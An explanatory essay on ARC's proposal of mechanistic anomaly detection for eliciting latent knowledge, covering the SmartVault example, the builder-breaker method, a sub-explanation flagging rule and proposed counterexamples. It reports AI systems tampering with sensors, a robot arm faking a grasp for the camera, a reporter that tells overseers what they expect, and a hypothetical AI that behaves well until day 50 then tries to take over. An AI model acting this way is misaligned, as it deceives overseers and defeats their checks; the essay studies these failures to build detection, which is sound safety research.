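# Worst-case counterexamples to mechanistic anomaly detection

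## The proposal and what would count as a counterexample

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed method for catching harmful behaviour by an AI system when its overseers cannot see the harm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, set it out in 2022. The method involves working out why a model behaves as it does on trusted data, then flagging any later case in which the model does the same thing for a different reason. ARC wants a version that works in the worst case, so even one coherent story in which the method fails counts against it. Much of the debate has consisted of looking for such stories.

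Ordinary anomaly detection is much older than the mechanistic kind. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, illustrates it in an interview with Filan (2023) with a factory that makes widgets. Nobody at the factory can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so the staff measure every widget and hold back any that is a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This works as long as bad widgets measure differently from good ones. Xu worries that an AI system could do something harmful while every available measurement stays normal. To catch such cases, he wants to look for anomalies in the reasoning that led to the output.

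### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that started this line of work, introduced the standard example, a building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate it well, so its owners hand the controls to an AI system. The system is built around a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of vault actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the forecast videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose forecast would earn the best judgment.

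Nothing in this loop refers to the diamond itself. An action sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, scores as well as one that stops a thief. Both are tampering, because they make the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened. A stronger search makes the problem worse, because it finds plans too complicated for anyone to follow. This has already happened on a small scale. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman recalls that OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, and that the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. Xu tells Filan that the diamond always stands for a human being who is happy, healthy and alive.

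The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also think something has already gone wrong if the owners must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system they installed to guard it.

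The accuracy of the predictor's forecasts is a reason to think one can do better. To forecast correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, even though the forecast video shows no sign of it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the report.

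### Builder and breaker

The 2021 report treats research on ELK as a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a hypothetical world, the test case, in which the method might go wrong. The builder says what the method ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes something bad it could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the scenario is inconsistent. The breaker needs a new scenario if the builder succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new method.

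In the report's first round, the builder attaches a second output to the predictor, the reporter, and trains it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The training questions all concern situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and the builder hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly in harder situations. As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets (graphs of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it). The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's net has a variable for what lies at each point in space.

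In that world the builder wants a direct translator, a reporter that reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the human ones. To find the diamond, it would search the points in space until it reached the one containing the diamond. The breaker offers a human simulator instead. This reporter uses only the opening video, the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters give the same answer to every training question, so the training data doesn't favour the direct translator. On a hard question, where the tampering would fool a person, the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong.

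After losing that round, the builder proposes having one person operate the vault and try to fool another. The operator, who knows the plan, supplies the correct answers, which defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more careful observer, one who checks for every software flaw a human operator could have thought to exploit. This reporter does perfectly in training but still misses tampering that humans can't understand. Nobody can compute such perfect inference, so Christiano and colleagues then replace it with the best inference the reporter can manage.

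Nobody in this exchange believes that a real neural network runs a tidy Bayes net, and the authors say so. They argue that the test case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so the method must not fail in it, "regardless of how likely that is". ARC uses the word "plausible" in a similarly weak sense. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), which describes the same procedure, asks for "plausible" failure stories, but he explains in the comments that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible" and calls this a low bar.

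A story must still be plausible to count as a counterexample. Christiano gives the example of a story in which an AI system predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. He replaced it with a story in which the AI system merely thinks in terms unfamiliar to people, and the original difficulty came back. The ELK report also sets aside a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", on the grounds that ordinary training techniques that favour simpler models would rule it out.

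ARC works this way mainly because Christiano and colleagues fear that a method good enough for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. Christiano also finds it easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to characterise how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use toy cases, since a worst-case method has to handle those too. He put the chance of finding a strategy that works in the worst case at 25–50%, and expected that a failed search would at least produce some simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable.

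Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) cites a precedent from cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They did not think this was usually true, but a scheme that survives such an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. Shlegeris also distinguishes two situations that he thinks researchers, including himself, often confuse. If something is actively searching for loopholes, even a rare loophole matters because the search will find it. If a process might reach a bad result only by chance, the frequency of bad results matters.

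Both situations arise in the vault. The planner searches for whichever actions look best, so even a handful that can slip past the safety check are a serious problem. But gradient descent, which trains the predictor, does not optimize for a predictor whose internals defeat the check. A breaker who stipulates such internals has shown that the method can fail, but not how often it would.

A method that survives the game may still be unsafe. Christiano doesn't expect a proof, but at best convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a failure story, followed by far more applied work than theory. He also concedes that the problem is very imprecise compared with most theoretical problems. No one can write out a whole world the way a computer scientist can write out the exact graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Under the ELK report's rule, it should always be possible to add detail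 to a counterexample on request, much as a mathematician should be able to formalise an informal proof. A counterexample is suspect if no one can supply that detail.

### The normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a builder's move in this game that doesn't need a trained reporter. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and does. In these situations, the predictor's output follows a pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it remains the same object from one frame to the next. Random pixels would not do this. In the interview with Filan, Xu calls the pattern a fact that demands explanation.

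Once training is over, the weights alone determine what the predictor does with an input, so there should be an explanation of its predictions that mentions only the weights and the inputs. ARC sets aside the explanation that also appeals to training, which is that training fitted the predictor to reality, and in reality diamonds stay where people put them. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up photons that bounce off a stable arrangement of atoms, and because the arrangement does not change, neither does the picture. This is the "normal reason" for a diamond to appear on camera.

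Suppose a robber removes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a perfect-looking fake. The picture does not change, but the explanation no longer fits because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom copy. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance that left the arrangement as it was. Tampering with the camera breaks a different step in the explanation, where photons from the diamond reach the sensor.

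ARC also states the idea in a general form. Let *f* be the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let *D* be the trusted data, on which *f* varies around its average E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, ARC asks how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones. An innocuous input is an anomaly if the model handles it in an unusual way, but a very unusual input handled in the usual way is not.

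It also matters which computation *f* includes. Xu would leave out the process that produced the plan and examine only the computation that leads from a proposed action to a picture of a diamond. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but accepts any reason for its still being in the vault.

The proposal depends on what "explanation" means, and ARC says it does not yet have an adequate notion of one. Its own attempt is the heuristic explanation, which derives a model's typical behaviour from its weights and inputs. Such an argument is weaker than a proof, and later considerations can revise it. A possible alternative is causal scrubbing, a technique from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Whether a case counts as a counterexample can depend on which notion one adopts.

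### Was that a glider?

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the proposal with an example from the Game of Life. The game is played on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space, it reappears after four steps, one cell further right and one further down.

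In this thought experiment, scientists cannot see the grid and do not know its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on every timestep when its cell is alive, which is 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 timesteps later on 0.1% of 0.1% of timesteps, or 0.0001%. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They hypothesize that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they do not know what it is made of.

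They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns. ARC supposes that the model works in the simplest way possible, by filling a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 timesteps, and outputting what A and B would have reported. The task is to explain why this computation yields so many A-B patterns.

A first attempt treats all cells as independent. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, this gives 5% alive after one step, about 0.75% after two, and a rapid decline from there. Because the argument includes no connection between A and B, it predicts A-B patterns only as often as chance would produce them and does not explain why they are more common than that.

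The second attempt adds a specific chain of events:

1. With a probability of about 0.004% per cell, the random starting grid happens to contain the five cells of a glider.
2. By the first argument, most cells soon die, so there is a fairly high probability that the glider's path is empty.
3. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and, 100 timesteps later, through B.

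The estimate is now about 0.004%, which is 40 times the estimate under independence and two-fifths of the observed rate. The argument ignores gliders that form after the start, which makes the estimate too low, and underestimates how much debris survives to block them, which makes it too high. ARC could correct for either error but does not, because even this crude version identifies the mechanism. An explanation like this is heuristic because it presumes that events are independent until someone points out a reason why they are not, and each such reason changes the estimate.

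The scientists can use the explanation to check whether a glider caused a particular A-B pattern. The explanation depends on two conditions, that the five cells of a glider appeared and that nothing got in the glider's way. The scientists look inside the model to see whether both conditions held in this instance. If so, a glider caused the pattern; otherwise, it was a coincidence or had another cause. Suppose one glider passes through A and a different one passes through B 100 timesteps later. The sensor readings are exactly those a single glider would produce, but no glider travelled from A to B, so the case fails the test. This case corresponds to tampering in the vault. A scientist with a small model could study the explanation and learn what a glider is. ARC doubts that anyone could do the same for a model with trillions of parameters, so it wants the test to run automatically.

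The test gets harder once the explanation improves. A fuller account of A-B patterns might include gliders at 0.004%, coincidences at 0.0001%, and, at 0.000001%, a different pattern called an acorn, which expands until it sets off both sensors. If the scientists now check only whether the explanation covers a given case, coincidences and acorns will pass along with gliders. In the vault, a thorough explanation of why diamonds appear on camera might include the fact that people sometimes tamper with cameras. ARC proposes checking whether some sufficiently large part of the explanation fails to cover the new case. It is not obvious in general that one can ask how far a heuristic argument covers a particular case. ARC is "tentatively optimistic", and thinks it can be done for at least one simple scheme, cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and similar statistics forward through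 a computation.

### What a breaker must supply

A counterexample to mechanistic anomaly detection is a case in which the predictor forecasts a good picture for some action, tampering causes that picture, and the method, applied correctly, does not flag the case.

Further conditions carry over from the game in the ELK report. The wrong answer has to be unambiguous. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but the report excludes borderline ones, such as a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years. The model must also know about the tampering. If the tampering deceived the model too, there would be no knowledge to elicit, and no method that examines the model could be faulted for missing it. The breaker must also respect the method's assumptions, chiefly that tampering is absent from the trusted data or at least very rare there, and that someone has found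 an explanation of the model's behaviour on those data.

Missed tampering is tampering that the method does not flag. A method is sound if it never misses tampering under its stated assumptions, so one counterexample that meets those assumptions shows that it is unsound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A method that flagged every plan would be sound, but it would be useless because the vault could never act.

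The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the method flags honest behaviour. A false alarm rejects a good plan but does not put a fake diamond in the vault, so how much it matters depends on how many good plans remain. ARC considers some false alarms mild and manageable, but severe when the AI system protects the diamond in a way that never came up in the trusted data. ARC's own glider test probably has this fault, because it would treat a glider from an unusual source, such as a "glider gun", as an anomaly. A breaker who produces a false alarm may therefore have shown that the method fails to solve ELK, though not that it is unsound. ELK requires telling safe diamonds from stolen ones in new situations as well as old.

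A third problem arises before the method gives any verdict, when nobody can find an explanation of the normal behaviour. ARC treats finding such an explanation as a separate research problem and thinks there is a good chance that it has no solution, "via this plan or any other". It also argues that if only this step failed, the rest of the work would still have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem.

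Keeping that problem separate affects how people argue about the rest. In the glider model, anyone can list the steps of the explanation and see which of them a new case violates, but no one can do this for a large neural network. A breaker who alleges missed tampering in such a network therefore usually has to assume the builder has an explanation, say what it would contain, and argue that the test still fails. The builder can dispute the contents, and without an agreed definition of "explanation" there may be no way to settle who is right.

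## The defence: test every partial explanation

A full explanation of the trusted behaviour may refer to tampering even if the trusted data contains none, because the predictor can assign tampering a small probability on those inputs. Christiano and Xu therefore test large parts of the explanation as well as the whole, and flag a new case if some part explains nearly all the trusted behaviour but not that case.

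As its post on gliders describes, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first looked for the simplest argument that captures most of the trusted behaviour, hoping that it would leave out rarities such as acorns. ARC doubts that this always works, so it now looks for any argument that captures the trusted behaviour but not the new case. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between the two sensors, acorns explain 0.01%, and the scientists require an argument to explain at least 99.9%. An argument that leaves out acorns still qualifies, so the test flags every acorn.

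### The rule

For the vault, the procedure that the Alignment Research Center proposes runs as follows:

1. Find an explanation π of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted data *D*.
2. Choose a tolerance ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour due to tampering or any other bad cause.
3. Consider every sub-explanation π′ that keeps some of the mechanisms in π, drops the rest, and still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on *D*. ARC calls these sub-explanations "plausibly good".
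4. For a new case *x*\* in which the diamond looks safe, work out how much of that appearance each plausibly good sub-explanation explains. The smallest amount is the score.
5. Flag the case if the score is low.

Write *e*(π′, *D*) for the share of the trusted behaviour that π′ explains, and *e*(π′, *x*\*) for the share of the new case that it explains. Then

score(*x*\*) = min { *e*(π′, *x*\*) : π′ ⊆ π and *e*(π′, *D*) ≥ 1 − ε }.

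ARC begins with a simple setting in which the diamond can look safe for *N* separate reasons, only one of which applies in any given case. The reasons have probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ on the trusted data, and a set of reasons is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ). Every score in this setting is either 0 or 1, so there is no need to choose a cutoff for low scores.

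The rule is sound in this setting, even though the owners of the vault do not know which reasons are bad. If the bad reasons together make up no more than a share ε of the total, the set of all the good reasons meets the condition in step 3, so it is one of the sets over which the rule takes the minimum. In a case of tampering no good reason operates, so this set explains nothing and the score is 0. The owners do not need to identify this set, because the score is the minimum over all the sets that meet the condition.

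Suppose the diamond looks safe in the trusted data because nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.95), because someone tries and the vault stops them (0.0499), or because someone tampers with the sensors (0.0001). Let ε be 0.001, so a sub-explanation must account for at least 0.999 of the probability.

| Reasons kept | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0000 | Yes |
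| No attempt, stopped theft | 0.9999 | Yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.9501 | No |
| Stopped theft, tampering | 0.0500 | No |

Keeping a single reason leaves at most 0.95, which is also too little, so only the first two rows count. If the new case is tampering, the first row explains it but the second does not, so the score is 0 and the method flags it. If the new case is a stopped theft, both rows explain it, so the score is 1 and the plan goes ahead.

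The full explanation in the first row covers tampering just as well as it covers honest cases. This does no harm because the rule takes a minimum, so one plausibly good sub-explanation that omits tampering is enough to bring the score down. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano accepts that some explanations will capture both the training cases and the tampered one, as long as others capture only the training cases. To produce a counterexample, a breaker therefore has to show that every plausibly good sub-explanation covers the tampering, not just one.

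In this example, any ε from 0.0001 up to just below 0.0499 gives the right verdicts. If the owners chose 0.00005, the rule could no longer drop tampering, and the method would miss it. If they chose 0.05, the rule could drop stopped thefts, and the method would flag the vault for stopping a theft. The range of workable values is wide because stopped thefts are about 500 times as common as tampering. If some honest reason were as rare in the trusted data as tampering, no value of ε would work, because any value large enough to catch the tampering would also flag the honest reason.

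Xu gives Filan a version of the rule in terms of variance. He asks whether any heuristic argument explains 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but not the new data point. If such an argument exists, the data point depends on a part of the model that accounted for at most a thousandth of that variance. Xu's version covers all arguments, whereas the one in ARC's post covers only parts of a single explanation π. Christiano would accept the wider search if it did not produce false alarms, but he thinks whether it does depends on unsettled details of how explanations work.

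Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, suspects a regress. If a second AI system must judge whether the first is reasoning in its usual way, a third may have to judge the second. Christiano replies that there is no second AI system. Finding an explanation, and then finding a part of it that omits the new case, are both problems in NP, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer even if finding one is hard. An untrusted searcher therefore could not pass off a bad explanation as a good one. But this check gives less protection when the rule clears a case than when it flags one. A sub-explanation that omits the new case proves that the rule should flag it, but clearing the case requires that no such sub-explanation exists, and a failed search does not prove that.

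### The first attacks

In the earlier example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A complete explanation of the steady picture includes both the stable atoms and the possibility that somebody studied the diamond and built an object that reflects light in the same way. The second route contributes almost nothing on the trusted data, so a plausibly good sub-explanation can drop it. The remaining explanation does not apply to the heist, so the score is low. Altering the cameras fails for a similar reason, because a sub-explanation can drop any route by which a picture of a diamond reaches the screen without light from the diamond.

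An atom-for-atom replica is harder to detect, because everything after the swap is normal and only the history of the atoms is unusual. But a partial explanation can leave out disturbances as large as the one that caused the swap and still account for nearly all the trusted data, so the method flags the replica too.

ARC works through the same problem with strawberries in its glider post. A strawberry is red, has seeds and tastes a certain way, and these properties normally occur together because strawberries share an evolutionary history. In an atomic replica, they occur together because a machine copied them all. The machine could have copied only some of them, so the correlation now depends on facts about the machine. ARC supposes that an argument must explain 99.9999% of the correlation in the trusted data, which is possible without any reference to copying machines. It therefore concludes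 that the replica would not count as a strawberry, and neither would a berry grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome or a strawberry that was smashed in transit and rebuilt.

The post's author first thought the verdict on the replica was a bug, then decided it was exactly right. A person who asks an AI system to transport them does not want it to kill them and create a perfect copy at the destination. A diamond's owner might feel differently and be content with a perfect replica. For that owner the flag is at worst a false alarm, so on either view the replica does not show that the method misses tampering.

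Ordinary fakes need more care than replicas. An imitation strawberry made in a laboratory fails the test only if imitations account for a tiny part of the trusted data. ARC notes that this requires defining the observations so strictly that very few fakes pass all of them. If many fakes passed, they would make up more than ε of the trusted behaviour, and no plausibly good sub-explanation could leave them all out.

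ARC suspects that stealing the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason "may be fundamentally impossible". It says that if a robber's action left the normal reason intact, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing. This would not be an adequate reply if the diamond were plainly gone. The defence does not need it in the fake-diamond and camera cases, because a step of the ordinary explanation no longer holds in either case.

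Filan puts a different kind of counterexample to Xu. He imagines an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over the world. Its reasoning on day 50 seems the same as on every earlier day, so it is unclear why the method would flag it. Xu replies by supposing that training stopped at day 40. The dangerous branch of the program never ran in training because the date check always gave the same result, and any explanation of the good behaviour would have to include that fact. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds, and the method can flag the case without knowing what the system plans to do next. It would also flag harmless changes in things that never varied during training, such as the arrival of a new year.

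### What the defence assumes

All of these replies depend on trusted data that contain almost no tampering. Xu argues that if the owners have a million samples and none of them is bad, the system cannot have been misbehaving much more often than once in a million cases. This gives a rough way to choose ε, but only if the owners can recognise a bad sample, and the vault is a problem because they sometimes cannot. When Filan raises a related worry, Xu suggests starting with an untrained policy (the part of an AI system that chooses actions), which acts at random and could not hack the sensors. If the diamond looks safe under that policy, it is safe. The owners could then ask whether the diamond looks safe for the same reason under a more capable policy. Xu says he does not quite know how this would work.

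The defence also assumes that if every small heuristic argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to the new input, the predictor does not know that anything strange is happening. Christiano describes this as a fuzzier, philosophical claim. It connects the score to what the predictor knows. Without it, a high score would show only that the method had found no anomaly, and the owners would have no reason to believe that the diamond was in the vault.

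The defence also assumes that somebody has found π, and Christiano readily agrees that this or any other step could fail. In 2023 Xu told Filan there was a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years. Xu thought the most likely outcome was that ARC would get nothing.

Finally, the mechanisms in an explanation have to be separable. The rule makes sense only if choosing a sub-explanation is like choosing terms from a sum. If any division of the cases were allowed, one could always cut out the new case and keep the rest, and the method would flag everything. The list of reasons in the worked example has the right form because each reason has its own probability and dropping one leaves the others unchanged. Xu expects a neural network to contain a "layered mess" instead, in which mechanisms split, combine and act on one another, and he doubts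 that one could point to a program and count seven distinct mechanisms in it.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best example of an explanation with separable parts is cumulant propagation, a method of estimating the average output of a computation from low-order correlations among its intermediate quantities. It grew out of the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state as a default. Someone who knows the averages of *X* and *Y*, but nothing about how they are related, should estimate the average of their product as E[*X*]E[*Y*]. The exact formula is

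E[*XY*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*),

where the covariance Cov(*X*, *Y*) measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets this term to zero until somebody gives a reason not to.

Cumulants extend this idea. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order describe relationships among three or more quantities, which can include repeats of the same one, and are all zero for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the network's weights to calculate those of each layer in turn, up to the output. It keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order, so the result is usually an approximation.

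Xu explains to Filan why averages alone are not enough. Suppose a quantity averages zero and the next step of the computation squares it. If one tracks only averages, the estimate for the square is zero, which is too low if the quantity varies at all. Adding the variance corrects the estimate. It also gives the argument a separate part that one can include or leave out, which is the kind of part the rule needs.

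A small version of the vault shows how that might help. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each report 1 if they detect a diamond and 0 otherwise, and a diamond is present in half the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond a quarter of the time. In fact they do so half the time, because the same diamond sets off both. Now let *D* be 1 when a diamond is present (*D* no longer stands for the trusted data), and let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be 1 when something else sets off the camera or the plate, which happens only when there is no diamond. The camera reads *D* + *N*₁ and the plate reads *D* + *N*₂. Both report a diamond when the product of the two readings is 1:

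(*D* + *N*₁)(*D* + *N*₂) = *D*² + *DN*₂ + *N*₁*D* + *N*₁*N*₂.

The two middle terms are always zero, and *D*² is the same as *D*. This leaves *D* + *N*₁*N*₂, with one term for the diamond and another for the case in which both sensors go wrong together. Suppose the second term averages 0.0001 on the trusted data. Dropping it leaves 0.5 out of 0.5001, or 99.98% of the behaviour, which is enough when ε is 0.001. If a robber has taken the diamond and set off both sensors, *D* is 0 and the remaining explanation gives 0 where the true product is 1. Xu regards such a complete failure, in an explanation that loses almost nothing on average, as the sign of a different mechanism.

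ARC describes such parts as links between statistics. One link runs from the variance of "diamond safe" to the covariance of the two sensors, and another runs from the variance of "robber tampers" to the same covariance. A sub-explanation can keep the first link and drop the second. ARC also hopes to use these links to stop the method from flagging honest but novel defences.

Without the second term, the explanation still allows the robber to set off the camera and the plate individually, but it does not conclude that both are on. No consistent description of the world could have that form. Xu sees this as an advantage of cumulants. When Filan asks why ARC does not use a full probability distribution, chosen to be as uncertain as the known facts permit, Xu replies that any real distribution in which each sensor is on must also make "both sensors are on" true. A list of statistics does not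 have to be consistent in this way, so one can drop a mechanism without consistency requiring it to be put back.

This algebra is still far from a real explanation. A correlation holds across many cases, and the glider post says it is unclear, outside cumulant propagation, what it means to explain a correlation in a single case. "Explaining at least 1 − ε" is also harder to define outside the simple setting, in which dropping a reason can only reduce the share explained. Christiano and colleagues think that a valid heuristic argument can sometimes make an estimate worse, so removing part of an explanation could improve the estimate. They list six properties that a good heuristic estimation method should have, such as leaving the estimate unchanged when given irrelevant arguments, and they know of no method with all six.

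Cumulant propagation has since done well at estimating averages. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied it to multilayer perceptrons, basic neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They gave the networks random weights and estimated the average output over Gaussian inputs. The usual method, sampling, runs many inputs through the network and averages the results. The researchers prove that, for small enough error targets, their best algorithm matches sampling's accuracy in less time by a factor of the network's width, up to constants. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks with a more common type of unit and four hidden layers of 256 units each, cumulant propagation beat sampling at computing budgets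 spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

These results show that one can derive a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it. But these networks had learned nothing, so they contained no model of diamonds or robbers for an explanation to divide into mechanisms. Running time is another obstacle, because in the basic version of the algorithm each additional order of cumulants multiplies it by roughly the width of the network.

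The anomaly test has advanced much less. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's own views, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The proof for a list of separate reasons therefore has no counterpart yet for a trained network.

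## The objection that the normal explanation can also cover tampering

The rule catches tampering by dropping the reason the diamond still looks safe, which it can do only if that reason accounts for no more than ε of the trusted behaviour. Suppose the diamond is gone but still looks safe for the most common reason in the earlier example, which has probability 0.95. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must include that reason, so they all explain the new case and the plan goes ahead. A breaker can therefore look for tampering that makes the diamond look safe for a reason too common for the rule to drop.

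Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma proposed cases of this kind in comments on ARC's original post, and David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, added others in 2025. Most of these cases succeed if an explanation can stop at a general concept, such as permanence or the pursuit of power, but fail if it must also include how the model applies that concept to each input.

### A concept that only resembles permanence

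In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Kumar contrasts two explanations of why the diamond appears on camera. In the first, which is mainly about the world, there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and a predictor with a human-like picture of the world forecast what they would show. The second, π, traces how the predictor's circuits turn inputs into forecasts. Both hold on the trusted data, but Kumar worries about a new input on which only π holds.

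This could happen if π contains a step that looks like object permanence, the principle that things stay as they are unless something disturbs them. The step might describe a group of circuits that happen to behave that way on the trusted data but not elsewhere. Or the predictor might have a concept close to "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. In either case, the model's usual mechanism would produce the forecast even though there was no diamond in the vault.

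In his reply, Christiano is happy to suppose that the model's concepts are as strange as possible, provided they produce the appearance of stable diamonds. But he does not accept Kumar's first explanation as a heuristic argument, because such an argument needs more than the claim that the predictor works. It must include which activations (the values inside the network) are correlated and why this leads to human-like predictions.

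Christiano then asks Kumar what is happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed. It might be something familiar, such as a swap or a doctored camera, or something entirely beyond human understanding. He also asks what circuit, with what explanation, would naturally cover both the diamond ordinarily staying in place and this event. Christiano is less worried about a predictor that just predicts the wrong picture, since its owners could train it on the new data.

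One can try to supply the circuit for a swap. Suppose the predictor has no concept of a particular diamond and instead predicts a picture of a diamond whenever the condition "whatever is on the pedestal will look as it did before" holds. It holds if nobody touches the pedestal, and also if a robber leaves a perfect-looking fake. If π could start from this condition, Kumar would be right, because the condition also covers the theft, and no plausibly good sub-explanation could drop it, since it accounts for all the trusted behaviour.

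But ARC wants an explanation that starts from the weights and inputs, so π must also cover why the condition holds. On the trusted data, it holds because nothing in the plan disturbs the pedestal, whereas in the theft it holds because the plan includes a fake that matches the original. The predictor has to account for the fake, since most thefts leave an empty pedestal and it must predict those correctly too. A sub-explanation can omit the matching fake and still cover nearly all the trusted data, so the rule flags the theft.

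The breaker could use a cruder predictor that leaves out the robber and always predicts that the pedestal will look the same. This predictor would be right about this theft by luck and wrong about clumsier ones. It would also contain no information about the tampering, so the case would not count as a counterexample. Kumar needs a predictor that accounts for the swap through a calculation with no part specific to swaps.

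Nobody in the thread describes such a predictor. The builder may ask for one under the rules of the game, so Christiano's reply succeeds against the case as Kumar states it, but it doesn't rule out a better case. Christiano calls his view tentative and thinks that making the scenario more precise depends on a clearer notion of "explanation".

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Kumar also argues, though he says he is not very confident, that no counterexample to ARC's approach is possible. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that the diamond will look safe, knows that it is unsafe, and makes its forecast for the usual reason. Kumar thinks a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe can't be making that forecast for the usual reason.

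If so, ARC has only defined "the predictor knows a fact" to mean that some mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from that fact. ARC would then declare ELK solved because one can search for such explanations and compare them. The attempt to build a circuit for the swap seems to support Kumar. If the fake affected the calculation, a sub-explanation could drop it, and if it didn't, the predictor did not count as knowing about it.

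Christiano first replies that the approach could fail in several ordinary ways. ARC might not find a suitable notion of explanation, or a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a particular input. There might be so many sub-explanations that the method raises false alarms everywhere, or finding explanations might take too long.

Christiano also denies that the link between explanation and knowledge is a matter of definition. People can judge intuitively that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms, even though they cannot define "know", so they could look for a model that clearly knows a difference that no heuristic argument captures. They could also avoid the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which gradient descent produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from the normal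 reason for the sensor readings. He says ARC ultimately cares about this second kind of case.

His third suggestion is to run the method on actual models, once the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has formalised heuristic arguments and can find them. The ARC post describes some small worlds that would be suitable. In one, a robot moves around a grid and can push a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. After 200 timesteps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, a pressure plate reports the weight on it, and a model learns to predict all three readings. The readings might look right because the diamond stayed in place, or because diamond-coloured objects ended up in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. Researchers can inspect the grid to see which happened, so they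 would know if the method missed a case.

Christiano admits that success on such a test would not prove that the method catches tampering in the real world. He still thinks it would be stronger evidence than most alignment methods have, because he sees no reason for this method to stop working when AI reaches roughly human level.

This answers the charge that the approach is unfalsifiable in principle. The search for a tampering model does not rely on the word "know", so ARC could not escape a counterexample to that search by redefining the word. But in practice, a breaker can hardly win until people agree on a definition of a heuristic argument, because the builder can always hope for a definition that nobody has thought of.

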